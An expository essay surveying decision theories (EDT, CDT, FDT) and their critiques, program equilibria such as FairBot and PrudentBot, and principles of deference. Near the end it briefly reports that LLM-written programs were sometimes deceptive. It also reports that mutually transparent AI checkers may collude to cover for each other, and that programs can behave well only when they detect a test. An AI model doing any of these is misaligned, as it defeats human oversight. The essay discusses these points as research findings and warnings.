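An owner who follows EDT pays, because once the letter has arrived, the house has termites if and only if the owner refuses. The tickle defence fails here because even an owner who knows they will pay still regards refusing as evidence of termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because whether the house has termites depends neither on the payment nor on how the owner reasons. If 1% of houses have termites, owners who pay lose $10,990 on average and owners who refuse lose $10,000.

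### One diagram for three theories

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, fit EDT, CDT and FDT into one kind of diagram. In a mechanised graph, every variable has a second variable behind it, its *mechanism*, which fixes how the first responds to its inputs. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. For the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the relevant part of the diagram looks like this:

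```
Row's rule ─────────→ Column's rule
    │                       │
    ↓                       ↓
Row's move            Column's move
    │                       │
    └───→ Row's payoff ←────┘
```

An evidential decision theorist supposes that it has learned Row's move. It infers Row's rule from that move, then Column's rule from Row's rule, and finally Column's move. A causal decision theorist supposes that it sets Row's move and erases the arrow leading into it, so it can't infer anything about either rule from the move. A functional decision theorist supposes that it sets Row's rule, and both moves follow from that rule.

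The arrow at the top is open to dispute because it depends on what setting Row's rule means. If it means physically changing how one machine turns its source code into behaviour, the other machine doesn't change, so the arrow disappears and the shared source code appears above both rules as a common cause. If it means changing what that code does wherever it runs, the arrow belongs there. MacDermott and colleagues call the second reading logical causality. They also describe an "updateless" CDT, which chooses a whole rule for responding to observations but considers only physical causes. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor studied the agent's rule, but it defects against a twin because nothing physical connects one twin's rule to the other's.

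| Theory | What the agent does in the diagram | Move against a twin | How somebody could learn the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Conditions on its move | Cooperates | Watch similar agents choose |
| **CDT** | Sets its move | Defects | Assign moves to similar agents at random |
| **Updateless CDT** | Sets its rule, physical arrows only | Defects | Assign rules to similar agents at random |
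| **FDT** | Sets its rule, logical arrows included | Cooperates | No known method |

The last cell describes what MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. Nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn from observation or experiment what depends logically on its rule. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula takes the graph *G* as given, so in every worked example a theorist has drawn the arrows by hand.

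MacDermott and colleagues think an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It conditions on the agent's rule instead of the agent's move, so it needs only records of how similar agents fared. It cooperates with twins, and it refuses to pay for the termite letter, since a habit of paying is no evidence about termites before any letter arrives. They find that it differs from FDT only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. The game with the forgotten home town is probably another such problem. For most practical purposes, correlations among rules may provide the same recommendations as logical causality with less difficulty.

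### What if a fixed function gave a different answer?

To use FDT, Row has to compare what would happen if its procedure output "cooperate" with what would happen if it output "defect". But the procedure and its inputs are fixed, so one of these outputs is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. Philosophers call an impossible supposition like this a *counterpossible*.

In Schwarz, *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal sets out three difficulties:

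- When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, which is how they prove it false. From a mathematical falsehood everything follows. If FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars and a round square.
- An agent that supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's representation theorem, which covers both CDT and EDT, also covers FDT. Joyce's theorem assumes coherent probabilities.
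- The supposition concerns what the procedure does everywhere and always. If FDT recommended something else in this problem, would it still recommend the same things in others? Without an answer, an agent might choose an act here because of its benefits in some quite different situation.

The second difficulty concerns whether an FDT agent is a maximiser in the usual sense. The agent picks the option to which its formula assigns the highest number. Savage and Joyce proved the stronger result that sensible preferences can be represented by such numbers, but if Schwarz is right, nobody has shown this for FDT.

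Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People also notice when somebody is predicting them, and think about how the prediction would change if they acted differently. An agent only needs to answer narrow questions of that sort.

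This reply works while Row is still deliberating, because Row doesn't yet know what its procedure will output, so both outputs are open to it in the way the conjecture is open to a mathematician. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be almost certain that it will take one box, and must still ask what would happen if it took two. The agent is then supposing something it is almost certain is false, which is different from not knowing whether it is false.

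They add that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can physically perform only one act, but it must still imagine performing others. The parallel is imperfect because it is logically impossible for a function to have a different value, whereas somebody's hand could have moved differently without breaking any rule of logic, though this might require a different past or a small miracle.

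Row could instead ask, "What if I used a different function?", which supposes something possible. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected this because the predictor has modelled the function Row actually uses. To get the right answer, Row would have to imagine the predictor predicting as if that function behaved differently, which again means supposing something impossible. Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem", which is also possible. This seems to work for predictors, whose forecasts depend on the kind of agent they face, but it doesn't obviously work for twins. Row's being a different kind of agent wouldn't make Column a different kind, so Row would still defect, as in updateless CDT.

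### When do two minds run the same procedure?

The probability *r* makes sense only if there is a fact about whether Column runs Row's procedure. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and omits it wherever ours shows one. The calculator computes something different from ours if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive" there. Nothing inside the calculators determines which is true. The same physical process may also count as running many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

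MacAskill raises a related difficulty about how predictors work. A predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two can do better than chance. She isn't running anybody's algorithm, so on a natural reading of FDT her forecast is only correlated with the agent's choice, and FDT recommends two boxes. He thinks most realistic predictors are like this, so FDT would recommend two boxes in most versions of the problem that motivated it. Abram Demski, commenting on a draft, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill replied that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction.

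Suppose a gene makes people take one box and also causes the box to be filled by some physical route. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone sees the gene, predicts one-boxing and fills the box for that reason. FDT's supporters presumably want to recommend taking one box. MacAskill asks how sophisticated this person has to be before the recommendation changes, and thinks it implausible that a tiny change in her sophistication should matter so much.

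The flip is less troubling than he makes it sound. Every theory that compares two numbers has a point at which its recommendation changes, and EDT's changes when the chance of a match passes 2/3. If similarity comes in degrees, *r* can rise gradually as the onlooker's model improves, and the values of the two options will change gradually too. But FDT lacks a way to measure that similarity. The calculator example is easy to set aside when two machines run identical code on identical hardware, because the obvious translation between them is to change nothing. There is no obvious translation between two people who learned to reason in different languages and different families, and FDT doesn't supply one.

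### Blackmail, a bomb and a miserable life

Other objections are that FDT makes definite recommendations but that they are absurd. MacAskill describes two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn to death anyone who takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent, predicted that it would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. She left a note explaining this. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor. FDT recommends the left box because, if the agent's procedure output "left", the simulation would have output "left" too, there would almost certainly be no bomb, and the agent would save $100.

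This violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. The principle is very hard to deny as advice to somebody looking at a bomb. But an agent built to go left will almost never find a bomb there, so a designer should build that agent unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion.

In a more everyday case from Schwarz, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is sure never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal to future blackmailers. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Yudkowsky and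 Soares consider a similar case in which paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer targets only people she expects to pay, refusers do better on average as long as she wrongly targets fewer than one in a thousand of them. If she makes more mistakes than that, FDT recommends paying.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. FDT's supporters also count the people who never had to face one. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent with a good life overall, though even the engineer would avoid FDT in a world where somebody punished its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds as unfair. They say that the outcome of a fair problem depends only on how the agent behaves in it,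 and that they know of no fair problem where FDT loses. They have no formal definition of fairness and admit that finding one is difficult. For example, if somebody punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would, the outcome depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts the recommendation and maintains that agents who do best overall would have the children. Whether they do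 best depends on whether we compare them only with childless CDT agents who exist or also count those who were never born because their fathers followed CDT.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as at an impasse. They are probably stuck because they are evaluating different things. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether FDT assesses acts, agents or procedures. FDT does well as a standard for procedures, but an adviser who meets the agent in front of the bomb can assess only acts.

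#### Caring instead of computing

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents who cooperate is to change what they want. Suppose Row follows CDT but adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of Column's (setting aside whether the two scales are comparable). If Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to Row and defecting is worth 4. If Column defects, cooperating is worth 4*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, cooperating is better for Row when *w* is above 1/3.

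This is the same threshold as before, so an observer who sees Row cooperate in the example game can't tell whether Row thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Column shares its procedure, or whether Row cares about Column more than a third as much as about itself. The observer could tell by watching Row play other opponents. A caring Row will cooperate even with someone who certainly won't cooperate back, while a selfish FDT agent will defect against anyone whose move doesn't depend on its procedure. Schwarz would build the caring agent. He grants that it would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but thinks such problems practically never arise.

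### A simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, used simulations to try to settle which agents do better. The main experiment was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. Of its 10,000 agents, a third were FDT agents, a third were unconditional cooperators and a third were defectors, who represented CDT. Before moving, each agent got a signal that identified the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds of random pairings, 1% of the agents reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% switched to a random type. High scorers were more likely to reproduce, and low scorers were the most likely to die.

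With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 3, and the other's cooperation raises it by 6. An FDT agent should therefore cooperate when *r*, the chance that the opponent both is an FDT agent and has received the same signal, is above 1/2. At the start, an FDT agent whose signal indicates another FDT agent has an *r* of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it cooperates. After any other signal it defects. With this policy, FDT agents averaged 6.8 a round in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population.

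When Topper then set the signal to be right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At around 65%, they eventually took over. This follows from the formula, which gives an *r* of about 0.45 with a 60% signal and 0.51 with a 65% one, once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. FDT agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When defectors began as a large majority, FDT agents won only with mutation. Without it, defectors kept outnumbering them by about nine to one.

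The simulation's design produced much of this result. The program guaranteed that two FDT agents with the same signal would make the same move, and the FDT agents knew it. They didn't have to discover which agents resembled them, and no agent could fake a signal. Topper also notes the oddity that FDT agents kept defecting whenever the signal wrongly indicated another type, even when only FDT agents were left. An agent with no decision theory that followed the rule "cooperate with whoever looks like me" would have scored the same in most of these runs. The simulation therefore supports the claim, which many theorists would accept, that agents who can recognise each other benefit from conditional cooperation. It provides little evidence about whether subjunctive dependence is the right reason for that cooperation.

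In another of Topper's experiments, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A third of them guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. In the first round the FDT players guessed 21.05, exactly two-thirds of the expected average, because each assumed that the other FDT players would guess the same number. The CDT players guessed 23.68. But Topper had told the CDT players to ignore one another when estimating the average, which CDT doesn't require. A causal decision theorist can't treat its own guess as affecting anyone else's, but it can notice that a third of the players think the way it does.

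### Votes and low offers

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that FDT can make sense of voting. Suppose ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If it is common knowledge that all of them follow CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to. If all of them follow FDT and know it, each sees that the others will reach the same conclusion she does, so they all vote.

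This result depends heavily on her certainty that the other nine share her procedure. Suppose instead that each of them independently shares it with probability *r*, and otherwise stays at home. Voting is then worthwhile if *r*⁹ × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which requires an *r* of at least about 0.46. In a real election, she needs many others to decide as she does, but not all of them. Suppose she values victory at 100 and staying at home at 1. If 1,000 supporters of her candidate decide as she does, and together they raise the chance of victory by 5 percentage points, then voting is worth 5 to her and she should vote. If only 50 do and the effect is proportional, voting is worth 0.25 and she should stay at home.

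Topper argues that if she stayed at home, the people most like her would too, which would be disastrous for the views they share. This assumes that people who reason alike also vote alike. If equally many of the other candidate's supporters use the same decision procedure, their votes cancel out hers and her allies', and the argument gives her no reason to vote.

Bargaining has a similar structure. Suppose Column proposes how to divide 10 between them, and Row can accept or refuse. If Row refuses, both get nothing. Under CDT, Row accepts any offer above zero. Suppose also that Column has probability *r* of foreseeing Row's rule, in which case it offers the least Row will accept. Otherwise, it offers 1. If Row accepts any offer, it gets 1. If Row refuses anything less than half, it gets 5 when Column foresees this and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5*r*, so refusing low offers is better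 when *r* is above 1/5.

By the same reasoning, Row should hold out for 9, which needs an *r* of only 1/9. But Column could also adopt a rule of never offering more than 1 and hope that Row foresees this rule. FDT doesn't determine which player should adapt to the other's rule. Sharing a procedure helps only a little. If neither player knows in advance which role it will have, every accepted division gives each an average of 5, so they have a reason to avoid refusals but none to prefer an even split.

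In all of these cases the recommendation depends on *r*, and people usually have poor evidence about it. Topper thinks people are transparent enough, because their faces and manners reveal their intentions, which poker players make a living from reading. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the theory to matter more for computer programs, which are easier to copy and often easier to predict. For two strangers, past games could show at most how often people like them made the same move. A match rate of 70% would fit an *r* of 0.4, which is enough for cooperation in the example game, but it would also fit an *r* of zero and a common upbringing, in which case FDT recommends defecting. To tell these apart, Row would have to look at how Column decides.

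## What happens when agents can read each other's decision procedures?

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's move. Row no longer has to infer from past games how Column decides, because Row's program can inspect Column's program. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program.

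Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the idea and developed its general theory, but the idea is older. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit it to J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988, and R. Preston McAfee had described a similar program in 1984. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the everyday example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop does this, none can gain by undercutting the others, and all can charge the monopoly price.

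In a program game, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate, because Row's choice of program affects what Column's program does. Row doesn't need functional decision theory (FDT) to take that effect into account.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

All the early papers describe the same program, now usually called *CliqueBot*. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two match, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot in the example game, each gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1. The two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

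CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Two people who wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

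It would be better for Row's program to respond to what Column's program does, however Column wrote it. The obvious method is to run Column's program and copy its move, but two programs that run each other never finish, as in matching pennies. Van der Hoek and colleagues look instead for moves that are consistent with both programs. If each program copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If one copies and the other does the opposite, nothing is. (A reflective oracle could settle such cases, but ordinary programs don't have one.)

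### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues describe *FairBot*, a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express facts about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

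It is harder to see what two FairBots do. If both find proofs, both cooperate and the proofs are correct. If neither finds one, both defect, which also seems consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules out the second possibility:

> If PA can prove "if PA can prove *P*, then *P* is true", then PA can prove *P*.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves *P*, then *P*" only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway. This may be surprising, since the quoted statement only means that a proof of *P* could be trusted. For example, if PA could prove that it contains no proof of 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

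The theorem's proof uses a sentence *L* that means "if PA can prove *L*, then *P*". Suppose PA can prove *L*. Then it can also prove that it can prove *L*, and from these two facts it can prove *P*. By the theorem's assumption, *P* is then true. So if PA can prove *L*, then *P* is true, which is what *L* means. PA can prove each of these steps, so it can prove *L*, and therefore *P*.

Suppose Row and Column each submit a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let *A* be the statement that Row's program cooperates with Column's, and *B* the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's.

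1. Column's program cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*. So if PA can prove *A*, then *B* is true.
2. Row's program cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*. So if PA can prove *B*, then *A* is true.
3. If PA can prove "*A* and *B*", it can prove each of them separately.
4. So if PA can prove "*A* and *B*", then "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because they use only the source code and simple logic. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
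6. Both programs find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It also means that the two FairBots form a program equilibrium. Row could get more than 3 only by defecting while the other player cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The same argument works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so it matters which move a program tries to prove the other will make. *CupodBot* cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two CupodBots with enough time to search prove that they will both defect, and so they do, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

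In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved an open problem by proving that when FairBot and CupodBot have the same limit on the length of their proofs, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the two moves everywhere in both programs turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates when its opponent defects, so it must be the one that defects. They checked their proof with Lean, a computer program that verifies mathematics.

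A real program can't search for a proof forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots defect if the limit is too low for any proof to fit, but cooperate once it is high enough.

### Cooperating only when it matters

FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, which cooperates with everyone. FairBot gets 3, although it could have had 4 by defecting. *PrudentBot* avoids this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and that the other program defects against *DefectBot*, which defects against everyone. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both conditions, and so does another PrudentBot.

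PrudentBot needs stronger axioms than PA to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything and PA can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it also considers how its opponent treats some third program, such as DefectBot. It can't tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart just by how they treat it, because both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with them.

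One defense of defecting against CooperateBot uses the example of a person who has a cold and would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This situation has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to return its cooperation.

A player has more reason to be careful about defecting against CooperateBot when the other player has chosen a program strategically. Oesterheld told Filan that a player might mix CooperateBot with programs that check how others treat CooperateBot. Suppose Column submits CooperateBot half the time, and otherwise a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot gets 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against the other program, for an average of 2.5, while FairBot gets 3 against both.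 No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody can write another that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to run the other program without looping forever. With a small probability *ε*, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it passes its own source code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the output.

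If two of these programs meet, Row's program will usually run Column's, which will usually run Row's again, and so on. But each run has a chance *ε* of cooperating without simulating the opponent, so the chain eventually stops, after an average of (1 − *ε*)/*ε* simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies it, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

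In the example game, an unconditional defector gets 4 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3*ε* on average. That is less than the 3 from cooperating as long as *ε* is below 2/3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help. If a program can't tell a simulation from the real game and cooperates with probability *p* in either, its average payoff is

$$1+3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)\,p$$

This increases with *p* when *ε* is below 2/3, and reaches 3 when *p* is 1.

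A smaller *ε* protects better against defectors but takes longer. With an *ε* of 0.1, the program gets 0.9 against DefectBot instead of 1, and needs nine simulations on average to cooperate with a copy of itself. With an *ε* of 0.01, it gets 0.99 and needs 99.

The table shows what Row gets from each program, assuming that the proof searches are long enough:

| Row's program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an identical program | Against the same program with an extra space |
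|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Simulating program (*ε* = 0.1)** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that programs that use different methods can cooperate too. In his simplest example, Row's program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". This is easy to prove against a simulating program, because that program either cooperates outright or copies Row's move. So both programs cooperate.

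### Too many equilibria

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a name that game theorists use for similar results about repeated games. It says that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The players could get these payoffs by each choosing a move, or independently randomising between moves.
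- Each player gets at least its *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. The program lists what each player should do if all the programs match, and how to punish each player whose program doesn't match. In the example game, the punishment is to defect, which limits the other player's payoff to 1.

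Suppose the program tells Row to cooperate 60% of the time and Column to always cooperate. Row then gets 3.4 on average and Column gets 1.8. Column would get more if both always cooperated, but it would get only 1 by submitting a different program, so this is an equilibrium. Row could even demand to cooperate only a third of the time, which would leave Column with exactly 1. Two DefectBots also remain an equilibrium.

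The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, which is bad for both players but easy to find. The program game has infinitely many equilibria, and the players have to settle on the same one. If Row submits the program for the equilibrium where Row gets 3.4, and Column submits the program for the one where Column gets 3.4, the texts don't match, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Reading each other's source code lets the players enforce an agreement, but they still need another way to reach one.

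This is less of a problem when one outcome is best for everybody. In the stag hunt, a hunter could submit a program that hunts stag if it can prove that the other program will, and otherwise hunts hare. It never hunts stag alone, so it gets at least 3, the value of a hare. By Löb's theorem, two such programs both hunt stag and get 4 each. But when two players divide 10 between them, each prefers a different division. Barasz and colleagues say that versions of FairBot for such games leave the players with a bargaining problem and don't help to solve it.

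#### Three or more players

Oesterheld's simulating program can't sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows. It may also never finish when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *ε*, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average, which is more than one when *ε* is below 1/2.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by having each program act as if it were in a repeated game. The program draws random numbers to determine how many rounds have already been played. If there have been none, it moves immediately. Otherwise, it simulates every program in each earlier round and responds to the whole history. Each simulated program gets a shortened list of random numbers, which puts it in an earlier round, so the simulations eventually end. The programs have to store their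 results because recalculating them each time would make the expected running time infinite for small values of *ε*.

If all the programs use the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than its threat point. Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation can't sustain everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their example involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces:

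- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who runs off alone gets 14, and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everybody gets 9 whatever the third does. One lawyer can't stop a pirate who runs off.

To deter the first pirate from running off, the other two must both hire lawyers when he does. But suppose his program runs off with probability 3/4, and each of the other programs simulates it using its own random numbers. Each simulation then shows him running off 3/4 of the time, independently of the other simulation and of what he actually does. Both pirates hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, so he averages 10.75, which is more than he would get by cooperating. (If they punish him by running off themselves, he still averages about 10.66, because he gets first pick.) With shared random numbers, the two simulations would give the same result, and the other pirates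 could punish him together.

### What the source code doesn't reveal

Finding proofs takes a lot of computation. A program that tried every string of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 20 would have to check about 10<sup>130</sup> strings. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. Simulation avoids that difficulty, since a program can run a network without proving anything about it.

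A program that can read another's complete source code may not be able to predict what it will do if the other player has private information. Suppose Column's program cooperates only when Column's costs are low, and it gets those costs as a separate input. Row's program then can't prove whether Column's will cooperate. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to such cases by using programs whose actions and disclosures can both depend on the other program.

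A player might also show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues study *partial transparency*, in which each program gets only some evidence about the other. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its program's move without changing the evidence the other program gets. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the outcomes of program equilibria are just the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

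A player who can only test the other program on sample inputs can deter bad behaviour only if that program can't distinguish a test from the real game. A program that simulates its opponent relies on the same assumption, since an opponent that recognised simulations could cooperate in them and defect in the real game.

Even imperfect inspection can give Row a reason to cooperate. Suppose Row replaces a FairBot with a program that always defects, and Column's program notices the switch with probability *t*. Row gets 1 if it does and 4 if it doesn't, for an average of 4 − 3*t*. This is less than the 3 Row would get from mutual cooperation when *t* is above 1/3. Row's reason to cooperate under FDT had the same threshold, but that threshold applied to the chance that Column shares Row's procedure. Nobody knows how to measure that chance, while it is much clearer how to measure a detection rate.

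### Program games in practice

People have held tournaments for programs that read each other's code, and most entries were much cruder than FairBot. Oesterheld recalls one from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner included those words and defected anyway. Filan took part in a more recent tournament that limited the programs' length and running time, and many of those programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a certain string. Such a string is easy to fake, so these programs were responding to how their opponent's code looked rather than to what the opponent would do.

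*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists only one earlier published study that used machine learning in program games, which fixed most of the programs' structure in advance. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had large language models write the programs themselves. They tested how well leading models could predict and classify other programs' strategies, then had models submit programs against one another in pairs and in evolving populations. The models also revised their programs over repeated games. Some of the resulting programs cooperated, even though no logician had designed them, while others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

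Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs could learn about each other in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain. It also increased the amount that evolved in simulated populations, where programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The researchers consider this a warning about AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, because two such systems that cooperate may be covering for each other.

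### Maximising and following

As Filan remarks about CliqueBot, these programs don't calculate expected utility. FairBot's code contains no reference to payoffs. If mutual defection paid 5 each instead of 1, two maximisers would defect, but two FairBots would still cooperate and get 3 each. FairBot's move changes with the other program's move, as long as it can prove what that move will be. Describing FairBot as a conditional follower therefore gives better predictions than describing it as a maximiser.

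FairBot copies Column's choice, whether Column cooperates or defects, without assuming that Column is better informed. Copying doesn't fully explain what two FairBots do, since each one's choice depends on the other's. They cooperate because both search for proofs of cooperation, and two CupodBots defect because both search for proofs of defection. Two simulating programs cooperate because one of them eventually cooperates without simulating the other.

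PrudentBot is closer to a maximiser. It gets payoffs of 4, 1 and 3 against CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, the highest any program could get against each. But it applies two fixed tests that its designers chose for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it would apply the same tests if the payoffs were different.

The players who submit the programs are easier to describe as maximisers than the programs are. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by replacing their own, so the players' payoffs explain why they chose FairBot, even though FairBot doesn't take those payoffs into account. If the payoffs changed after the players had submitted their programs, the players might want to replace the programs, but the programs would still respond to each other as before.

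## What is it to defer to another agent's judgement?

Unlike FairBot, people usually defer to someone because they think that person is better informed, as a newcomer to a valley might defer to an old hunter. Philosophers also ask how to defer to "experts" that aren't other people, such as objective chances, one's own evidence, or one's later self.

### Copying the expert's probabilities

The most popular principle of deference is *Reflection*, which tells an agent to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning what they are. Let *π* be the newcomer's probabilities and *P* the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. For every set of probabilities *ρ* that the expert might have, Reflection requires that

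$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho$$

Deference becomes difficult when the expert isn't sure of being the expert. Suppose a newcomer wants to follow whichever of two hunters, Ida and Otto, knows the valley better. In world *a* that is Ida, in world *b* it is Otto, and the newcomer thinks the two worlds equally likely. Ida is 70% confident that she is the expert, and Otto is 60% confident that he is. So whichever hunter is the expert is a *modest expert*, one who is not certain that its own opinions are the expert ones.

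Now suppose the newcomer learns that the expert's opinions are Ida's. Ida must then be the expert, so the newcomer should be certain that she is. But Reflection requires the newcomer to adopt all of Ida's opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the expert. These two requirements conflict however small Ida's doubt is, so Reflection rules out deferring to anyone who might doubt that they are the expert. That can't be right, because sensible experts often have such doubts.

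*New Reflection* repairs this by letting the expert in on the secret:

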